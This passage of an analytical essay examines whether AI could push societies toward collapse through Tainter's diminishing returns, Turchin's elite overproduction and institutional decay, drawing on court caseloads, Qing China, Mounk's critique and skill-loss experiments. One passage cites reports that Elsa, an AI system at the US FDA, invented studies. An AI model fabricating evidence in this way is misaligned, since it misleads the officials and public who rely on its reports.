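The office is twice as efficient as before but needs 50% more officials. If it can't hire any, its 25 officials will decide 20,000 claims a year and leave another 10,000 undecided. After three years, 30,000 people will be waiting, and clearing the backlog would take a year and a half even if no new claims arrived.

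To stay within its old budget, the office could spend at most 80 minutes on each claim, a third of the original time. That may be impossible if part of the work can't be automated. If an official needs 80 minutes to interview the claimant and reach a decision, AI would have to do everything else instantly and for free to keep costs from rising.

A larger budget can still give better value if enough of the new claims are sound. If half the original claims were sound, the office spent 40,000 hours to find 5,000 people who were entitled to help, or eight hours for each. With AI, it spends 60,000 hours on 30,000 claims, so it must find 7,500 such people to do as well as before. That requires 2,500 of the 20,000 extra claims, or one in eight, to be sound. If the proportion is lower, the public pays more for each person helped than it did before AI.

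In federal courts, the number of docket entries made in the early months of self-represented cases has grown to about 2.6 times its earlier level. If every entry took the same amount of work, courts would have to spend about 61 per cent less time on each to keep the total constant. By comparison, the Home Office's summarising tool cut the time spent reading transcripts by 32 per cent.

### Falling returns to research

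The falling returns that Tainter finds in research matter because societies rely on new technology to meet their growing costs. With Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, he studied American patents and found that the number of inventors per patent had risen over time. According to the transport researcher Steve Melia's essay *Peak Complexity*, they concluded that growth through technology would require an increasing share of society's resources, which can't continue indefinitely. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reached a similar result in 2020, calculating that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

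Both studies measured research by people. In 2026, AI systems solved famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that researchers had failed to solve for decades. This undermines the part of the argument that depends on a limited supply of researchers. A society can now get more mathematics without spending more than twenty years training another mathematician. These solutions also weaken the assumption that the problems still open must be too hard to solve at a reasonable cost.

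A single year of spectacular results from AI can't establish a trend in either direction, so it doesn't show that returns have stopped falling. AI may have made every problem cheaper to solve while each new problem still costs more than the last. To find out, economists would have to track the cost of comparable results over several years, including computing, electricity and AI development as well as salaries.

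Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer check every step. Even a large number of such proofs needn't overwhelm anybody. But to check whether a drug is safe, somebody has to make it, give it to patients and wait. If AI proposes a thousand promising drugs for every one that hospitals can test, medical research will have the same problem as the courts. The benefits that Tainter has in mind, such as more food or cheaper energy, usually come only after this slower kind of work.

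### When AI postpones the problem and when it speeds it up

AI is most likely to lower costs where an institution controls how much work it receives. A statistics office chooses which surveys to run, and the officials who used Consult sorted a single set of replies, limited by a closing date. These savings could give a government a reserve for the next emergency, which Tainter's failing societies lacked.

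But the government has to leave the reserve unused. If rules become easier to write and administer, ministers may write more of them. Officials already make images and slides that nobody would have asked for a few years ago. In the network model by Schunck and colleagues, higher productivity delayed collapse for a long time, but the administration kept growing. Shin and colleagues' work on early states also suggests that societies grew larger once they had better ways of processing information. AI could therefore support a larger and more complex government for decades, which would postpone the diminishing returns Tainter described but leave more to maintain when returns fall again.

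The problem gets worse sooner when two sides use AI against each other. Melia describes a similar contest in computer security, where companies add a new safeguard each time scammers get past the last one, customers end up with more passwords and codes than they can remember, and fraud still costs more every year. The same could happen to a tax office if it bought AI to find errors and companies bought AI to contest its findings. Both would spend more, and the office would collect the same tax.

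An overloaded office that can't hire has two other options, and both affect self-government. It can make itself harder to reach by charging higher fees or limiting appeals, which would hurt people with little money most. Or it can let AI decide. The Home Office designed its tools so that officials can't use them to make a decision, but that restriction would be harder to maintain if claims tripled. If an institution gave up its own judgement because it had too much work, its loss of capacity would have caused it to lose control.

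AI also replaces some costs with dependence on suppliers. The British government built Redbox, its own AI assistant for officials, which had 5,330 users at its peak. It stopped developing Redbox after large technology companies began to offer similar tools, often within software contracts it already had. This was probably the cheaper choice, and the government published the code so that others could use it. But an office that has reorganised itself around a supplier's product will find it hard to refuse a higher price. Some users at the Department for Business and Trade had difficulty readjusting when they lost Copilot after only three months.

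The suppliers have dependencies of their own. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) applies Tainter's ideas to digital technology and describes what chip production requires. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that can etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, leads their production. A chip factory also uses a great deal of electricity and about 15,000 tons of water a day. Human clerks need food and wages, but they can keep working through a war or power shortage on another continent. The accounts of an office that replaced them with AI would show the wages saved but not the risk of such a disruption.

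Girard and colleagues argue that such systems create ratchet effects, meaning that a society that has organised itself around a technology can't easily go back. They want societies to use less digital technology, and the effect they describe makes that harder. It would also make it harder to simplify a government in an emergency.

Staff may also be unable to repair the systems they use. Melia's smart electricity meter cut off his heating. The supplier replaced it with another that didn't work either, then insisted that the fault was in his house. He blames systems that customer service staff neither understand nor control, and expects AI to make such problems more common. He admits that his evidence is mostly personal experience, and AI might equally help staff find faults. But if an AI system wrongly rejects a claim and nobody in the office can work out why, officials can't correct the mistake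 and the claimant has little to argue against.

The Byzantine government could cut its costs in the seventh century because it had land to give its soldiers and the soldiers could farm. A modern government that wanted to simplify would need people who could do the work without AI software, and it may no longer employ them.

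## Elite overproduction and whether AI would cause it

If AI takes over the work of officials, lawyers and analysts, both they and the students training to join them will be left without those jobs. Many will be ambitious, well connected or in debt. Structural-demographic theory treats such people as a main cause of political breakdown, because disappointed members of the elite turn against the state and recruit followers among the poor. Tainter's theory explains how a state uses up its reserves, but not who then turns against it.

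### Goldstone's three pressures

The American sociologist Jack Goldstone set out the theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). He wanted to explain how governments with armies, bureaucracies and money could lose control, and why revolutions had come in waves, one in the mid-seventeenth century and another around 1800. Goldstone recalls in *Demographic Structural Theory* (2017) that he found his answer partly by luck, while helping to teach a demography course as a graduate student. He learned that the post-war baby boom had crowded American universities, raised the government's costs and filled the labour market with young workers. He wondered what a longer period of population growth would have done to a farming economy.

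In the library he found that the population had grown substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900. It had hardly grown from about 1450 to 1550 or from 1660 to 1760, when Europe, China and the Ottoman Empire were free of such upheavals. He concluded that growth puts pressure on a society in three places:

- The population: more workers compete for jobs and more families for land, so wages fall and rents rise. Many people move to the cities, where they can organise more easily.
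- The elite: higher rents and growing towns make some families rich enough to seek office, but a government short of money can't create enough posts for them. This is elite overproduction. Some of the losers become a counter-elite, organised against the existing order.
- The state: armies grow and costs rise, while both the elite and the population resist new taxes.

Goldstone's professors rejected his proposal to study this. One of them, Theda Skocpol, a leading scholar of revolutions, told him that people aren't passive animals who rebel when their numbers grow. But the theory leaves room for choice. Turchin, who developed it further, compares revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly and somewhat predictably but nobody can foresee the event that releases it.

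### Failed candidates in Qing China

*Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a counter-elite that almost destroyed a state. China's population grew fourfold under the Qing, but the number of high offices stayed about the same. Men reached these offices mainly by passing a series of examinations. The pass rate for the metropolitan examination fell from 6.4 per cent of 5,000 candidates in 1737 to 3.5 per cent of 6,000 in 1850.

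The government's lack of money made this worse. Between 1820 and 1850 it sold more than 315,000 degrees to raise revenue, which added degree holders but no posts for them. The Taiping Rebellion broke out in 1850 under Hong Xiuquan, who had failed the examinations four times. His cousin and fellow leader Hong Rengan had failed them five times. More than 20 million people died before the government suppressed the rebellion in 1864.

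The three pressures together peaked between 1840 and 1850, just before the rebellion, as the theory predicts. They explain the end of the dynasty less well, since it survived for another sixty years and the pass rate had recovered to 5.5 per cent by 1890. Orlandi and colleagues argue that this recovery came too late, but they could have said the same whenever the dynasty fell.

### An index that multiplies

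Goldstone combined the pressures in an index, the Political Stress Indicator, which Turchin later adapted to the modern United States. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the formula:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP, or mass mobilisation potential, measures hardship in the population. EMP, elite mobilisation potential, measures competition within the elite, and SFD is state fiscal distress. For the United States they calculate them as follows:

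MMP = (1/w) × (share of people living in cities) × (share of people aged 20 to 29)

EMP = (1/ε) × (e/s)

SFD = (national debt/GDP) × (share of people who distrust the government)

Here w is a worker's wage and ε is the average elite income, each divided by GDP per head. The elite's share of the population is e, and s is the number of government employees per head. The stress on the elite rises if its members earn less relative to GDP per head, or if there are more of them for each government post.

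Turchin and Korotayev calculate both elite figures from the wage. They assume that the elite divides whatever the economy produces beyond workers' pay, so that ε = (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. The elite grows whenever wages are below a certain level, w₀, because there is then more surplus to attract people into it:

de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

The constant μ₀ determines how fast this happens. Substituting the expression for ε into the elite component gives EMP = e²/(s(1 − λw)). If wages and posts stay the same, doubling the size of the elite quadruples the stress, because twice as many people compete for the same posts and each has half the income.

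In a hypothetical country, half the population works (λ = 0.5), and the shares of young people, city dwellers and government employees stay constant.

| Pressure | What changes | The component grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Relative wage falls from 1.0 to 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Elite | Elite grows from 1% to 2% of the population | 3.33 |
| State | Debt rises from 50% to 100% of GDP, distrust from 40% to 60% | 3 |
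| Index | All three together | 12.5 |

The average of the three components would rise only about two and a half times. The product rises far more, which reflects the theory's claim that each pressure makes the others more dangerous. Frustrated graduates need discontented followers, and both have a better chance against a government that can't pay its soldiers. If the government in the example had kept its debt and its citizens' trust at their old levels, the index would have risen by a factor of only about 4.2.

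However, multiplying the components can compound their errors. If researchers overestimate the growth of each component by 30 per cent, they overestimate the growth of the index by 120 per cent. The index also has no natural unit, so a value 12.5 times as high doesn't mean 12.5 times as many riots. Researchers also choose different measures for different countries. For Qing China, Orlandi and colleagues used farmland per person, top degrees per head and the budget deficit. This is sensible where no wage or opinion data exist, but it gives researchers a lot of freedom to find a version of the index that fits.

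### The forecast for 2020

Turchin began gathering American data in 2006 or 2007 and had a working model when the journal *Nature* asked scientists for predictions in early 2010. He forecast that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. In the Hoover Institution's *Cliodynamics of End Times* (2024), he says he published the forecast to test the theory.

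Ten years later he and Andrey Korotayev checked it against an archive that counts political events in each country. They counted peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots of more than 100. In both the United States and Britain, the yearly number of each had fallen very low by 2010 and then rose about tenfold. France, Italy and Spain followed a similar course after 2010. The data ended in 2018, so they didn't include the American protests and riots that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020.

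Turchin deserves credit for forecasting against the trend. Collective violence in these countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, and in 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker published a well-known book arguing that violence of all kinds was in decline. Turchin named a decade in his published forecast and was right about the direction.

How much this supports the theory depends on how likely unrest was to rise anyway. Suppose the theory implied a 90 per cent chance of rising unrest, and somebody who knew nothing about elites would have put it at 45 per cent. One correct prediction then doubles the odds in favour of the theory, which is useful but far from decisive. Correct predictions in ten unrelated countries would multiply the odds by about a thousand. Unrest was unusually low in 2010, so it had more room to rise than to fall.

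Turchin and Korotayev could have made the same forecast without measuring the elite. They note that American political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and that another peak was due around 2020. They left this fifty-year cycle out of their model, but adding 50 years to 1970 gives the same result. The similar rise in five countries is also ambiguous evidence, because they had models for only two of them, and a shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis, might explain the rise in all five.

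More protest is also weak evidence of breakdown. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States outnumbered riots by about five to one, whereas riots dominated in the 1960s. Demonstrating is one way citizens try to correct their institutions, so more demonstrations could mean either that self-government is under strain or that people are exercising it.

Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos point out that the people who built the model also assessed its forecast, and that one accurate forecast can't validate a research programme. Of the 35 works they found that deal mainly with the theory, 16 apply it to a case and only two were meant to test it. Most of those 16 report a good fit without specifying what a bad one would have looked like. In September 2025 Orlandi and Turchin began a more demanding test by publishing projections for Japan up to 2050, which they plan to check after ten years.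 The projections are listed on Peter Turchin's website under *Work on Elite Dynamics and Inequality*.

### The elite figures came from a formula

The other test is *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023), by an economist at the European Central Bank. Georgescu points out that Turchin and Korotayev never compared their elite figures with data on actual elites. They derived both the number of elites and their incomes from wages, so the steep rise in the American index reflects inequality and the model's assumptions and isn't independent evidence that the elite had grown too large.

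Georgescu replaced the calculated figures with observed ones. She measured the elite's size by the share of households earning more than $150,000 a year, and its income by the share of national income going to the top fifth of households. In the model, elite incomes fall steeply from the late 1980s, but the observed incomes rose throughout. With the observed data, the index stays flat. The remaining components, such as wages, debt and distrust, explain only about 18 per cent of the year-to-year variation in American demonstrations.

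Her income measure also has a weakness, because a household that earns $150,000 has largely succeeded, while the theory is about people who tried to join the elite and failed. Her other measure, the number of law students relative to the population, comes closer to measuring that group. It was steady until 2009 and then fell. Law graduates' incomes dropped to 75 per cent of their pre-crisis level by 2011 but had reached 154 per cent of it by 2019. This is hard to reconcile with a growing surplus of lawyers.

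One part of Georgescu's criticism makes the theory more relevant to AI. The original version says that population growth pushes wages down, but she cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which automation accounts for 63 per cent of the variation in wage changes across groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, and the supply of labour for only about 11 per cent. If this is right, automation can create the first of Goldstone's pressures even where the population isn't growing.

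### Turchin's argument about AI

Soon after ChatGPT's success, Turchin applied the theory to AI in the essay *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*. He argues that the political effects of a technology depend on how much power the losers have. Between 1900 and 1960, cars and tractors reduced the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million, but this caused no unrest because horses have no social power.

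Since the 1970s, the wages of American men without degrees have stagnated and more of these men have left the labour force. Their life expectancy has also fallen recently. They can vote, but Turchin thinks they lack the leaders and organisations to do more than elect populists. In his view, a discontented population becomes a danger to the state only when a counter-elite organises it.

He says AI differs from earlier machines because it threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise. He believes a surplus of educated young people was the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011.

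He considers law graduates the greatest danger in the United States. For Americans who aren't very rich, a law degree is the surest route to political office, and lawyers, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, have led many revolutions. The number of American lawyers rose from 1.5 per 1,000 people in 1970 to 4 in 2010. Their starting salaries have split into two groups. About a quarter of the salaries that new graduates report are around $190,000, about half are around $60,000, and few fall in between. Many graduates in the lower group also owe $160,000 or more in student debt.

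Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. He concludes that if governments leave this to the market, AI will create a large class of able, indebted people with nothing to lose. He expects societies to adapt in the long run, but only after a severe shock lasting about a decade.

Several steps in this argument are weaker than they look. Automating 44 per cent of legal work wouldn't necessarily put 44 per cent of lawyers out of work, since cheaper legal services may attract more clients. Turchin's count of lawyers stops in 2010, just when law schools began to shrink. On the other hand, the recent growth in American federal lawsuits has come from people representing themselves, so more legal activity needn't mean more work for lawyers.

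The argument also differs from the theory it relies on. Goldstone's elites became too numerous because more people tried to join them, whereas AI would reduce the number of places. The index can represent this because the stress on the elite depends on e/s, so a government that used AI to halve its staff would double the ratio even with no more graduates. But s counts only government jobs, and the model has no term for jobs at the law firms and banks where most of Turchin's graduates hope to work.

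### Who belongs to the elite

In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that Turchin's theory seems plausible only because Turchin keeps changing what he means by the elite. Mounk quotes a review in which Francis Fukuyama complained that the term sometimes means the top 1 per cent of earners, sometimes the top 10 per cent and sometimes every professional with a degree. Mounk therefore tests a broad and a narrow version of the theory separately.

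In the broad version, the elite consists of prosperous people, and degree holders are the ones who expect to join it. Mounk replies that most of them do. Median household income in the United States is $80,610, but it is $117,600 for those with a bachelor's degree and $172,100 for those with a professional degree. When he wrote, unemployment was 4.1 per cent across the American workforce and about 5 per cent among recent graduates.

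In the narrow version, the elite consists of people with rare positions such as political office, a professorship or literary fame. Far more people want these positions than can have them, but Mounk thinks this is not new. New history PhDs outnumbered academic jobs about as badly in the 1970s as they do now. Most disappointed scholars and novelists can find other decent jobs. The people who have done most to upset American politics, such as Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon, also have little in common with unemployed historians.

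The criticism of the definition of "elite" is largely right, and it matters for AI. AI could displace tens of millions of the elite if the term covers everyone with a degree, but it has barely affected the number of elite positions if the term covers only holders of political office. Turchin's argument depends on both groups, because the frustration has to come from the broad one and the leaders from the narrow one.

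Mounk's point about Bannon is less effective. The leaders of a counter-elite don't have to be unemployed, because it may include successful people who turn against the existing order. But if anyone who leads a revolt counts as part of the counter-elite, the existence of a counter-elite can't be evidence for the theory.

Mounk and Fukuyama also think earlier writers explained the problem more clearly. Alexis de Tocqueville observed that revolutions often break out when conditions are improving, because people then demand more than the government can provide. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that rapid modernisation produces educated people faster than the economy produces jobs for them. In South Korea, literacy rose from 22 per cent in 1945 to 88 per cent in 1970, and in 1960 the law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb.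 Huntington thought that the more education discontented people had, the more extreme their politics would be.

This older theory concerns the gap between what people expect and what they get, so it doesn't need a fixed definition of the elite. It also fits AI better. In South Korea, expectations rose faster than opportunities, but AI could open the same gap by reducing opportunities after students have formed their expectations. For example, an American who started a four-year degree in September 2022 chose it before ChatGPT was released and graduated in 2026.

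### Graduate jobs and enrolment since 2025

Mounk's employment figures cover the job market that the class of 2024 entered, before AI systems could do a day's skilled work unaided. They are therefore stronger evidence against Turchin's account of the 2010s than against his warning about AI.

Later evidence shows some harm to workers at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed the records of a large American payroll company. They found that since generative AI became widespread, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed occupations. More experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed.

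In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. The two results are compatible because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Neither includes the effects of the much more capable systems of 2026.

In *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?*, published in Small Wars Journal in February 2025, the RAND researcher Timothy Heath argued that the surplus already existed. He cites a figure that more than half of American graduates are underemployed, or in jobs that don't require a degree, even ten years after graduating. But Mounk cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York finding that Americans were no more likely to be underemployed than three decades earlier, so the high level may not reflect a rise.

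Students have responded quickly. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, these programmes lost 18 per cent of their undergraduates and 27 per cent of their graduate students. Law schools shrank similarly after 2009. If people stop training for jobs that are disappearing, a surplus of aspirants may last only a few years.

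In Qing China, about 6,000 candidates took the metropolitan examination in both 1742 and 1850, although their chances had fallen by a third. High office offered a status that no other career could match, so families kept paying for their sons' studies. American students can choose another subject, and many did in 2026, when computing enrolment fell but total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly.

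But changing subject helps only if the new one offers better job prospects. Mounk distinguishes a surplus of graduates in a few fields, which even a fast-growing economy will have, from a surplus in most fields, as in South Korea. A student who leaves computing for accountancy or law may find that AI has affected those professions too. The fall in enrolment is therefore good evidence that students adapt when one profession declines, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if AI affected most professions together.

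The same question has come up in France. Turchin's website lists an October 2026 *Le Monde* investigation into sociologists' objections to his theory, in which he opposes restricting access to universities. In 2010 he had warned against expanding higher education beyond what the economy could absorb. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, but the 2010 warning gives governments little guidance on what to do with the graduates they already have.

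### Absorbing the surplus

Democratic politics may absorb the frustration of would-be elites. In November 2025 Turchin attributed the election of Zohran Mamdani, a socialist, as mayor of New York largely to graduates who earned barely enough to live on. If he is right, a frustrated group got what it wanted by voting, and the city's institutions carried on. The theory counts such frustration as a pressure towards breakdown, but in this case self-government would have worked as it should.

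*CRISES AVERTED* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examines the few past societies that met such pressures with reforms and avoided crisis. In nineteenth-century Britain, emigration and industrial growth gave ambitious people opportunities elsewhere, and a wider franchise gave more of the population a share of power. AI makes it harder to repeat the effect of industrial growth, since new industries might employ few people.

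Governments could also create jobs for graduates. Heath warns that this would be expensive and would encourage more people to seek elite careers. A reader who commented on Mounk's essay thinks universities and companies already do this by inventing administrative posts for people whose qualifications exceed their usefulness. If AI did the actual work, such posts would raise an institution's costs without improving its work. Elite overproduction would then cause the falling returns that Tainter describes, and a government might be unable to cut its administration for fear of the people it would have to dismiss.

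Rivalry within the elite can damage self-government even if the administration keeps running. Heath notes that in some developing democracies, where there have long been more people seeking elite positions than positions available, factions use courts and other institutions to exclude their rivals and keep the benefits of office. He thinks factions in rich democracies will be tempted to do the same. If they did, voters would find it much harder to remove the faction in power.

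### How much leverage displaced graduates would have

As Kulveit and colleagues argue, workers whom AI replaces can no longer put pressure on an institution by withholding their work. For example, tax inspectors whom AI had replaced could not disrupt tax collection by going on strike.

But the leaders of the Taiping Rebellion never had that kind of power. The Qing state had turned Hong Xiuquan away four times and didn't need him. He became dangerous because he could give many poor people an organisation and a cause. Graduates would still have that ability after losing their jobs, and AI might add to it, since one person could now produce the plans, legal documents and propaganda that once took a staff. But everyone else would have the same tools. If a warehouse worker with an AI assistant can organise a campaign as well as a lawyer can, the lawyer has lost the advantage that Turchin's argument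 depends on.

A counter-elite also needs followers. A reader of Turchin's essay objected that the United States no longer has an unusually large number of young people and lacks a revolutionary story about a better future. Turchin accepted the point about age, though he thinks it is a minor factor. The reader also quoted a later edition of Goldstone's book, in which Goldstone concedes that he understated the role of ideology. He argues that people facing hardship will only grumble separately unless they share a belief that their rulers are unjust and that change is possible. AI could help supply such a belief, because people who lose their work to it can name the companies that profit.

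The order in which people lose their jobs also matters. Heath argues that elites threaten a state because they have contacts in the army, the government and business. A 23-year-old who has never been hired has far fewer of these than a dismissed senior official. So far, the payroll evidence suggests that AI has hurt the youngest workers most, while their experienced colleagues have kept their jobs and have good reason to stay loyal. An employer that stops recruiting can shrink its staff through retirement without dismissing anyone influential. If most institutions did this, a large and well-connected group might never lose its position all at once, and the counter-elite that Turchin expects would be slow to form.

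## Institutional decay and the loss of skill and judgement

An institution can keep its budget and staff and still get worse at its work. Its rules may no longer fit the problems it faces, insiders may run it for their own benefit, or its staff may lose the skills they need. This failure to adapt is called institutional decay. It can happen without the rising costs that Tainter's theory requires, and without a counter-elite organising. Samuel Huntington, the economist Mancur Olson and Francis Fukuyama gave the best-known accounts of it, all before capable AI existed. Critics of AI have since argued that relying on it erodes skill and judgement, and researchers have begun to test this.

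### Three theories of decay

Huntington thought that governments decay when the demands on them grow faster than their institutions. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) he expressed this as three ratios:

social mobilisation / economic development = social frustration

social frustration / mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation / political institutionalisation = political instability

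Social mobilisation is the effect of literacy, city life and newspapers on what people expect. Huntington gave no units for his ratios, so they only summarise his argument. He considered an institution strong if it could take on new tasks, had many specialised parts, was independent of any one social group and stayed united during disputes. He therefore saw complexity as a strength, whereas Tainter stresses the resources needed to maintain it.

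Pakistan's first decade fits the theory. Pakistan and India inherited the same colonial civil service in 1947. India's Congress party was founded in 1885 and had outlived several generations of leaders. Pakistan's Muslim League had one main purpose, which it achieved at independence, and it relied heavily on Muhammad Ali Jinnah, who died a year later. Pakistan then had seven prime ministers in eleven years and held no national election before General Ayub Khan took power in 1958. Its army and civil service outlasted its parties, so the country lost self-government while keeping much of its institutional capacity.

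AI could add to the demands on institutions, as AI-written complaints probably already do in American courts. But Huntington was writing about new states, and most of the institutions now adopting AI are old.

Olson's *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) is about old, stable countries. He argued that they accumulate interest groups, which defend their privileges and block change. A group whose members earn a share s of national income gains from a privilege worth G to them, even if it costs the whole country L, as long as

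G > s × L

Suppose an industry earns 1 per cent of national income. A tariff that brings it £10 million and costs the country £500 million is worth lobbying for, because the industry's share of the loss is only £5 million. A federation of unions whose members earn half the national income would bear £250 million of the loss, so it would have good reason to oppose the tariff.

Olson's main example was Britain, which had gone centuries without invasion or revolution, had many craft unions and trade associations, and grew slowly after 1945. In West Germany and Japan, dictatorship and defeat had destroyed many such groups, and both countries grew fast. If he was right, the build-up of these groups would be one reason states become more fragile with age, as Scheffer and colleagues think they do.

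The main counter-argument is that damaged economies can grow fast just by rebuilding and copying richer countries' methods. Britain also grew faster than Germany for much of the 1990s and 2000s, after its governments had weakened the unions through ordinary legislation. Olson could reply that this confirms that interest groups do harm, but it also shows that a country can reduce their power without losing a war. The political scientists Virginia Gray and David Lowery tested the theory on American states in 1988 and found little support for it. Robert Putnam found that the Italian regions with the most clubs and associations had the best governments. But the economist Jac Heckelman reviewed 25 years of tests in 2007 and judged that, on the whole, they supported the theory. The theory probably describes a real pressure, but governments can resist it.

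Fukuyama's *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) gives two causes of decay. People keep following rules that no longer suit their circumstances, and insiders use their access to the state to protect themselves. His example of the first is the United States Forest Service, founded in 1905 and once a model of professional government. After huge fires in 1910 it made firefighting its main task, and from 1935 it tried to control every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. Ecologists later found that small fires clear away dead wood, so putting them all out makes later fires worse. The service dropped the rule in the 1970s, but by then many people had built homes near the forests and wanted protection. The service spent 16 per cent of its budget on firefighting in 1995 and more than half in 2015.

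Capture by insiders was worse in France under the monarchy. The crown sold public offices to raise money, and from 1604 the holders could pay a yearly tax that let them leave their offices to their heirs. When later kings tried to reform taxation, judges who owned their seats resisted, and the system was abolished only in the Revolution.

### Hartzog and Silbey's case against AI

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the American law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue that replacing officials with software would make institutions more rigid, even though software can't inherit an office or join a union and so might seem to cure the decay that Olson and Fukuyama describe. They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or law, which organisations such as hospitals and courts put into practice. They claim that AI damages institutions even when people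 use it exactly as its designers intended.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI erodes expertise whether its answers are right or wrong. If the answers are usually right, employers value skilled staff less, and the staff get less practice. When somebody leaves, no successor learns the job from them and adapts it to new conditions. If the answers are wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. Hartzog and Silbey cite reports that Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration, invented studies.

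Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI short-circuits decisions by removing the points at which people reflect, object or explain themselves. If an insurer's software rejects a medical claim, the patient may learn only that the treatment now costs more, and so can't challenge the reason. Staff also lose the chance to notice that a rule is unjust. Hartzog and Silbey cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who declined to report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a computer error. They think an AI system would have no reason to take such a risk.

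Finally, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people. Colleagues who consult a chatbot talk less to one another and get less practice at handling disagreement. In a survey they cite, 54 per cent of workers who had received careless AI-written work from a colleague thought the colleague less creative, and 42 per cent thought them less trustworthy.

Hartzog and Silbey also claim that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, which is hard to maintain after AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. The argument about decisions is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. A system could be more accurate than any official and still leave citizens without a reason they could contest, which would reduce self-government while raising institutional capacity.

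### Perlman's reply

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. According to his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, they never specify what they are comparing AI with, but they seem to have in mind courts that always give reasons and universities devoted to free inquiry. Real institutions often fall far short of this, so Perlman thinks Hartzog and Silbey overstate the risks of AI and overlook cases in which it could help.

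Perlman's best example is legal help. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between an imperfect chatbot and no help at all, so it doesn't matter that a good lawyer would do better. He wants each use of AI judged by its benefits and drawbacks in a particular institution.

The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, thinks Perlman's question somewhat misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are warning of a loss that might be irreversible. But he adds that respect for roles and rules was already declining before AI, which he thinks is speeding up the decline. As an example of the earlier decline, he cites the *New York Times* reporters who in 2020 demanded a say over the opinion pages, which were outside their role.

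Perlman is right about the comparison, but his point also limits what his own side can claim. A chatbot that helps tenants this year could still leave a court with fewer competent clerks in ten years. Hartzog and Silbey have moved a little towards his position. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026), an interview with them, covers the case for AI tools built for a particular institution. If such tools would do less harm, the damage depends partly on design, and experiments can help to measure it.

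### What people can do after the AI is taken away

In the usual experiment, researchers give some people AI for a task, then take it away and compare their later work with that of people who never had it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. All then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI users averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to supervise AI. The AI users did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

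Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of every participant's screen. Groups of programmers who asked the AI for explanations, or checked that they understood its code, had average scores of 65 to 86 per cent. The groups that left most of the thinking to the AI averaged 24 to 39 per cent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the higher-scoring groups may have done better partly because their members were keener to learn.

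General users show a similar pattern. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI users solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

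That comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the early problems, which weak participants could pass with AI. A second experiment instead excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with AI users solving 71 per cent of the final problems and the others 77 per cent. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The loss was concentrated among people who had mostly asked for answers, who solved 65 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found the same kind of loss with logic puzzles, where people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone.

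The participants would not have forgotten how to do fractions in 15 minutes. They also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may have lost interest when the work became harder. These experiments are better evidence that people miss out on practice, or stop trying, than that they lose existing skills.

Some results suggest that using AI can instead improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. The AI group scored higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them.

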